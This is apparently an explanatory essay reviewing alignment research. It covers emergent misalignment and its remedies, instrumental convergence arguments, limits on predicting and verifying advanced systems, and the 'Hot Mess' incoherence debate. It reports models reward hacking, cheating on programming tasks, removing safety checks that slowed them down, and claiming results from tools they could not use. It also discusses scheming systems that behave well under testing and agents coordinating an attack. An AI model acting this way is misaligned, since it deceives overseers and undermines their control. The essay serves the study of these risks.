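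### Does fixing one failure fix others?

If many failures have one cause, a remedy for one should help with the rest. Emergent misalignment fits this prediction fairly well. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it for 35 steps on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code. Afterwards, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. However, it was still more likely to write insecure code than a model they had retrained on secure code, so the health advice had mostly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading beyond code.

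The speed of such recoveries may be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples also seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but the effect depended largely on a difference in response length. Wang and colleagues' result may not have the same flaw, but such experiments should use good and bad examples of similar length.

Failures that researchers did not deliberately create by fine-tuning are a harder test. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten such failures, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and privacy violations. For each failure, the agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and kept improving the ones that scored best. The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on new tests of the same failure and on larger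 models.

We can't tell from these main tests whether a remedy for sycophancy also reduces deception, because the agents worked on one failure at a time and in different models, such as sycophancy in a Qwen model and deception in one of Google's Gemma models. There are also reasons to doubt that remedies transfer easily. Methods the agents had improved using only one test did not generalize, even to other tests of the same failure, and Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one failure can make another worse.

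For that reason they treated all ten together when they moved to a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agents found about 2,400 training examples that brought its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Such a small set might work because the failures have a common cause, but it could also contain a separate lesson for each failure.

Researchers could help settle whether these failures share causes by applying each of the ten remedies to copies of one model and measuring all ten failures every time. If every failure had its own cause, each remedy would reduce only the failure it was meant for. If all ten had one common cause, each remedy would reduce them all. If there were a few causes, each remedy would reduce a group of failures. Deception and sycophancy might decrease together, for example, while prompt injection (following instructions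 hidden in a document) stayed the same. The researchers would also have to check that the models still answered harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would seem to have recovered from several failures at once. They could start with sycophancy, prompt injection and reward hacking, which Chen and colleagues studied in the same Qwen model.

### Goals formed by long reinforcement learning

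Nearly all of this evidence comes from short conversations with models that researchers altered on purpose, and it mostly measures what a model says in character. If a model says it would like to rule the world, that doesn't show it would pursue power through a long task. Forecasters worry more about final goals that might form while an agent learns from rewards over a very large number of tasks.

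There are reasons to think the results will carry over. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding o3-mini for inaccurate answers. A reward is only a number, without the many clues a written example gives about the kind of person who would write it. Since it was still enough, they suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. The agents that companies train today also start out as language models, so reinforcement learning can strengthen the same characters. Domingues and colleagues cite a study of the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use for real products. It found emergent misalignment after reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

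But the o3-mini experiment rewarded bad answers directly, and the model became less coherent as training went on, so Wang and colleagues reported results from before it became too incoherent. Long training on real tasks rewards success and could strengthen any habit that leads to it, whether or not a character in human writing has that habit. The agent that kept collecting keys it didn't need picked up that habit without imitating a villain. A language model could similarly learn to gather more computer memory than its task requires without becoming rude or cruel in conversation.

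In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a version of o3-mini learned to cheat on programming tasks about 80% of the time but scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. It was still more likely than a version that didn't cheat to claim results from tools it couldn't use and to remove safety checks that slowed it down. A version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned to cheat behaved similarly, and its toxic persona feature was somewhat more active than normal. This activity was a warning sign that the main test missed, but they had found the feature in models with a different problem. They add that longer training may change a model's representations so much that researchers need other tools to compare them.

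Released models also give reason for caution. After investigating cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that it could not identify a single root cause. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It found that biased reasoning had decreased in its models over time, and suspects that changes to its training environments were responsible. If so, a model's training environments may matter at least as much as the characters it has read about.

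Researchers could test this by giving copies of one language model long reinforcement learning in environments with different flaws. One environment might reward programs that pass visible tests, another reports that please a reviewer, and a third finishing quickly. All the copies would then do the same new tasks, which would include opportunities to lie, gather resources or switch off a safety check. If misalignment comes in a few forms, copies from different environments should misbehave in similar ways, and removing a direction found in one copy should improve the others. Removing it should barely help the others if each flaw produces its own habits, and developers would then have to look for each problem separately.

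## What can be predicted about an advanced system

People may never learn every way an advanced system could go wrong, but they can still predict some things about it. Suppose an AI much more capable than any person takes over running a container port. Forecasters could try to predict its knowledge, the methods it will use, its ultimate goals, and what it will do next.

An advanced system's knowledge is the easiest thing to predict about it. A system that runs a port, for example, will know the tides, because nobody can run a port without knowing them. It will probably also keep the cranes in good repair, because working cranes are useful whether its goal is to move cargo quickly or to earn praise from the port's owners. Its final goal is harder to predict, because in most months a system whose goal was safe, fast shipping would behave just like one whose goal was a high score on the monthly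 performance report. Nobody could predict which container it will lift at a particular time next week, because that depends on which lorries are late.

How much people can predict about an advanced system depends on whether general reasoners converge on the same concepts and beliefs, and on how wide the likely range of their final goals is.

| | Narrow likely range of goals | Wide likely range of goals |
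|---|---|---|
| Concepts and beliefs converge | Much of what it will know, roughly what it wants, and many of its means | Much of what it will know, and perhaps the means that serve many different goals |
| Concepts and beliefs don't converge | Roughly what it wants, if people have the concepts to describe it, but not how it will pursue it | Very little, unless people study that particular system |

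A narrow range of goals can still be unsafe. If training nearly always produced port managers whose goal was a high score on the report, people could predict that goal and plan around it, but it would still be misaligned. Many arguments about AI risk concern the top right cell, where people know roughly what a system understands but not what its goals are. They can then predict its behaviour only if the same means suit most goals.

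### Predicting means without knowing the goal

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue some of the same means, even if their final goals differ. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, because these would help with many different final goals in many situations.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow rejects the inference. A billion dollars would help him achieve many of his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Some people reply that getting resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is already assuming something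 about the agent's desires.

Gallow then tests the thesis with a model. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns each possible outcome a number for how much she wants it. The numbers are random, independent of one another, and favor no outcome in advance. Sia can also care about how she reaches an outcome. If she loves calculating digits of pi, for example, she may not want to stop to collect more computers. She always chooses the act with the highest expected utility, and Gallow asks which acts she is more likely to choose than if she picked at random.

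If the agent has only two options, its desires are as likely to favour letting people switch it off as preventing it. With more options or a series of decisions, Gallow finds three biases.

- **Leaving less to chance.** When Gallow draws the numbers from a bell curve, the spread in an act's expected utility is proportional to √(Σ P(w)²), where P(w) is the probability that the act leads to outcome w. An act with one certain result has a spread of 1, and an act that could lead to any of 100 equally likely results has a spread of 0.1. If Sia has two acts of the first kind and one of the second, the uncertain act is nearly always about average. It comes out best only when both certain acts are below average, which happens about 25% of the time, while each certain act comes out best about 37% of the time.
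- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose that if Sia keeps her desires she can choose between two results later, and that if she changes them she will end up with a third. Each result has the same chance of being the one she now wants most, so she keeps her desires two times out of three.
- **Having more choices later.** If Sia can take today's prize or wait for any of 99 later ones, today's prize is her favourite only one time in 100, so she will almost certainly wait.

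Gallow shows that the last of these differs from a drive to survive, though it can look like one. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play. He concludes that his results give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

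Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, object even to the bias towards keeping desires. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. This may show that changing goals isn't irrational. But a forecaster wants to know whether the agent will choose to change its goals, and Sia makes that choice while she still has her old desires, by comparing the results of keeping and changing them.

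A better reply to Gallow is that real goals are less random than Sia's. In his model, how much she wants a world with a million paperclips is unrelated to how much she wants one with a million and one. Most goals that training might produce would have more of a pattern. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which the pattern makes a large difference. The model divides the universe into regions, and the agent adds up how much it values what happens in each. If it is indifferent to a region, it prefers to drain that region's resources when they would be more useful elsewhere. Such an agent would seek resources much as Bostrom expects. But this prediction assumes something about what the agent wants, so it doesn't refute Gallow's main point. People can predict an agent's means without knowing its exact goal,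 but they need to know something about what kind of goal it is.

### From useful to catastrophic

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that people run together three claims. Applied to the port, they would be:

1. More electricity would help the system achieve its goal.
2. The system will try to get more electricity.
3. It will try to get so much that humanity permanently loses control of its future.

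An agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice most of them for power. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned, but that alone doesn't give it a reason to seize power.

To show that language models understand such limits, he told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why this would be wrong. The test is a fair reply to stories in which an AI takes an instruction absurdly literally. But it is weak evidence about what a system would do during a long task, because refusing in conversation doesn't require the model to give up anything.

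Thorstad's main target is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. They consider shuffling the rewards that an agent receives in the states it can reach. In most of the shuffled versions, the agent does better by going where it keeps more options. Suppose it can either shut down for good or go to a room where it can settle in any of four states. Across the shuffled versions, each of the five possible endings is the most rewarding equally often, so shutting down is best in only one version in five.

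Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In one it might count sheep, and in another goats. If Dreamland has 20 states, it contains the best ending 20 times out of 24, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there and stay. Developers could then prevent the danger easily. One could object that a sensible agent would value all those states about equally. Thorstad agrees, and concludes that the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

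Thorstad also doubts that shuffled rewards describe goals an agent could easily have had. There are more ways to rob, blackmail or murder an old woman than to help her across the street, so most shuffles of his own values would make him a criminal, but it doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be one. Counting scheming goals without asking how likely training is to produce them has the same problem.

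Defenders of the argument have two replies. One is that an agent can understand why a takeover would be wrong and not care, since what it knows need not determine its final goals. Thorstad accepts that this is possible but says that people have to argue for it. The other reply is that he tests too strong a claim, that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek catastrophic power. Carlsmith claims only that some misaligned systems would, and if companies released thousands of different systems, one might be enough to cause a catastrophe. That reply is sound, but we would then need to know how often training produces such a system, and we can't work that out from instrumental convergence.

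### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

Even someone who knows a system's goal may be unable to predict its actions. An ordinary chess player can't foresee every move a world champion will make, because if she could, she could play those moves herself and be just as good. But she can confidently predict that the champion will beat her. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who thought authors couldn't write realistic characters much cleverer than themselves. As a player gets stronger, a weaker observer becomes less sure of the individual moves and more sure that the player will win.

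Chess ratings put a number on the result. A player rated d points above her opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win is worth 1 and a draw is worth half. An advantage of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91, and 800 points gives 0.99. Nobody needs to know the moves to use the formula.

Spectators do need to know what the player is trying to do. A spectator who can't tell whether she is watching the engine Win or the engine Lose can't predict the result, and a stronger engine only makes her more likely to be badly wrong. In the same way, people who knew that the port system's goal was fast, safe shipping could expect short queues without understanding its schedule. If they were mistaken about the goal, their confidence in the system's skill would make their forecast worse.

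Skill also has to be able to affect the outcome. Two careful players will always draw at noughts and crosses, however brilliant one of them is, and the port system can't make the tide come in sooner. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes its outcome easier to predict than the outcomes of most tasks people would want an advanced system to do.

Vingean uncertainty is a problem for anyone who wants to approve a system's actions one at a time. A weak chess player can mistake a winning queen sacrifice for a blunder, or a move that sets a trap for a harmless one. A reviewer at the port could stop actions she recognized as dangerous, but she would probably reject some good plans and approve some bad ones.

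### What Rice's theorem forbids

If people can't foresee what a program will do, they might hope to examine its code and prove that it is safe. A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 limits how far they can automate this. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply this to alignment with the following informal argument.

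1. Suppose someone has written a checker that examines any program and always determines correctly whether it is aligned.
2. Write a new program that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the new program's own code.
3. If the result is "aligned", the new program does something harmful. If the result is "misaligned", it behaves perfectly.
4. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

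The theorem allows for a checker that is right about many programs and rejects any it can't settle, which is roughly how Rust's borrow checker treats memory errors. It also allows for proofs about particular programs. Developers can start from components already proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve the proof. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's design rather than try to establish it afterwards for an arbitrary model.

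In one of their designs, a second program, the judge, checks each of the model's outputs and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. As long as both programs always finish running, the final output is certain to pass the judge's test. But the guarantee covers only what the judge tests. If the judge blocks every crane movement over a person's head, the port system will never swing a container over anyone, but it could still let medicines spoil on the dock. Writing a judge that captured everything people care about would be at least as hard as the problem it was meant to solve.

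Agents make this harder because they act in a loop, and a long series of acceptable steps can have an unacceptable result. An agent might also never stop, so the judge would never have a final result to inspect. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest forcing every system to stop after a limited number of steps. In principle, people could then check every case. They would like there to be at most around 2^80 cases, but a computer that checked a billion cases per second would need 38 million years to check that many.

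Rice's theorem applies only to ideal computers with unlimited memory. Melo and colleagues reply that checking a real computer exhaustively would take a much bigger one, and checking that would take a bigger one still. This is a practical obstacle, and only to exhaustive checking. The theorem also doesn't show how many programs are misaligned, since it would be true even if every program anyone ever ran were harmless.

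### New ways of thinking

A proof of safety also has to state what counts as safe, and people can only write that down in terms they already understand. Kaarel Hänni, in *alignment is infinite*, argues that the work of alignment will never end. He thinks there are endlessly many new ways of thinking, and that any mind that keeps getting smarter will have to choose which to adopt. In his view, no fixed set of rules could guide all those choices well, because people often have to use a way of thinking before they can understand it.

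His examples come from history. He finds it hard to imagine someone in 1900 foreseeing the internet and working out how to manage it. Mathematicians have used axioms since at least Euclid, but they learned some of the most important facts about that method only two thousand years later, from Kurt Gödel and others. People without language could hardly have prepared for it.

Hänni's claim isn't a theorem, and it differs from both Rice's theorem and Arvan's argument about unlimited misaligned goals. Rice's theorem would hold even if nobody ever had another new idea. Arvan thinks people can't establish whether even one system is aligned, whereas Hänni thinks many particular problems are solvable. For instance, Hänni says that humanity next year will be a smarter system than humanity now, and that creating it is fine. He also thinks people could end the current period of danger by understanding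 the risk and banning artificial general intelligence.

One objection is that a fixed method can sometimes handle endless new ideas. A program that checks mathematical proofs works just as well on a proof that uses a new technique, because it tests only whether each step follows the rules. Hänni anticipates a version of this objection and replies that a method for handling new ways of thinking would itself have to keep developing, just as mathematics does. He has some support from Gödel, who proved that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor disprovable. Mathematicians who want to settle those statements need new axioms, and a proof checker can't determine which ones to choose.

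Fixed rules may work well where people can say in advance what a good result looks like, such as a valid proof or a crane that never passes over anyone's head. They are less reliable where a new idea changes what people should check for. If Hänni is right, a forecast about the port system should be treated as temporary. It might hold for years while the system improves its schedules, but stop holding soon after the system finds a new way to think about trade.

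### Do random errors make goals irrelevant?

Predicting a system from its goal works only if its behaviour serves one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, suggest that the failures of advanced systems may often serve no goal at all. They gave models the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split the errors into a systematic part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance.

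Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the correct dose of a medicine is 100 mg. A model that always recommends 110 mg has an average squared error of 100, all from bias. A model that recommends 90 mg half the time and 110 mg the other half has the same error, all from variance. A model that alternates between 100 and 120 mg has an error of 200, half from each source. Hägele and colleagues call the share from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0, 1 and 0.5 for the three models. They compare failures with high bias to the pursuit of a wrong goal, and failures with high variance to industrial accidents.

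Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors became. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but a larger share of their errors was random.

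The effect of size was less clear. In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, errors became less random with size on easy questions and more random on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger ones had less error from both bias and variance, but bias fell faster. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily.

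Averaging several answers reduces the random part of the error. With o4-mini, averaging E answers cut the variance to about 1/E of its original value and left the bias unchanged. If bias and variance start out contributing equally, averaging ten answers lowers variance's share of the error from 50% to about 9%. Averaging is much harder for an agent whose actions are irreversible. For example, a port can't unload the same ship ten times and average the results.

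Critics mostly object to the conclusions. The LessWrong user RobertM points out in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, although it makes almost no errors, and that a rock would count as perfectly coherent. He also says that in most of the experiments, larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones. On four of five groups of general knowledge questions, for instance, Google's larger Gemma 3 models were less incoherent than its smaller ones.

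Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the study, replied that having a model with such a small bias would be "a much better position to be in". He expects measurements like these to predict superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. In another reply, the team conceded that some of its writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, and said it had studied only whether a model's errors are consistent from one attempt to the next.

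*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look justified, so the extra scatter might come from the questions rather than the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

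Even if the measurements are right, random errors don't make a system's goals irrelevant. Suppose the port system slightly favours one supplier. Each decision shifts an average of $1 to that supplier, with random variation of about $10. In a single decision, the random part makes up 99% of the squared error. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the favouritism adds up to $10,000, while the random part is typically about $1,000 and makes up only 1% of the squared error. This calculation doesn't hold if one mistake leads to the next. Hägele and colleagues note that random errors usually build up over a long task unless something corrects them, and their results are consistent with this. A small, steady preference therefore matters most when a system makes many independent decisions.

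Answers can also vary from one attempt to the next because the model pursues different goals on different occasions. Suppose half the copies of an accounting system keep honest books and the other half embezzle carefully for months. The results vary widely between copies, but each copy that embezzles does so consistently. To detect this, researchers would have to check whether the errors within a single run all favour the same outcome, which the team said in their reply they hadn't studied. If the errors do favour one outcome, it still makes sense to talk about a range of goals, but the goals may vary between runs of one model as well as between models.

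A scheming system is a harder case because it would behave well in these tests and have few errors to measure. A group can also be dangerous without a single stable goal. One commenter under RobertM's post thinks Google is less coherent today than when it had fewer than ten employees, though far more capable.

Many agents can also fail in the same way. Suppose that most of a thousand agents join an attack on a company after exchanging messages. They would all be following one plan, but they would not have converged on it independently, and their behaviour would be weak evidence of how many would have attacked the company alone.
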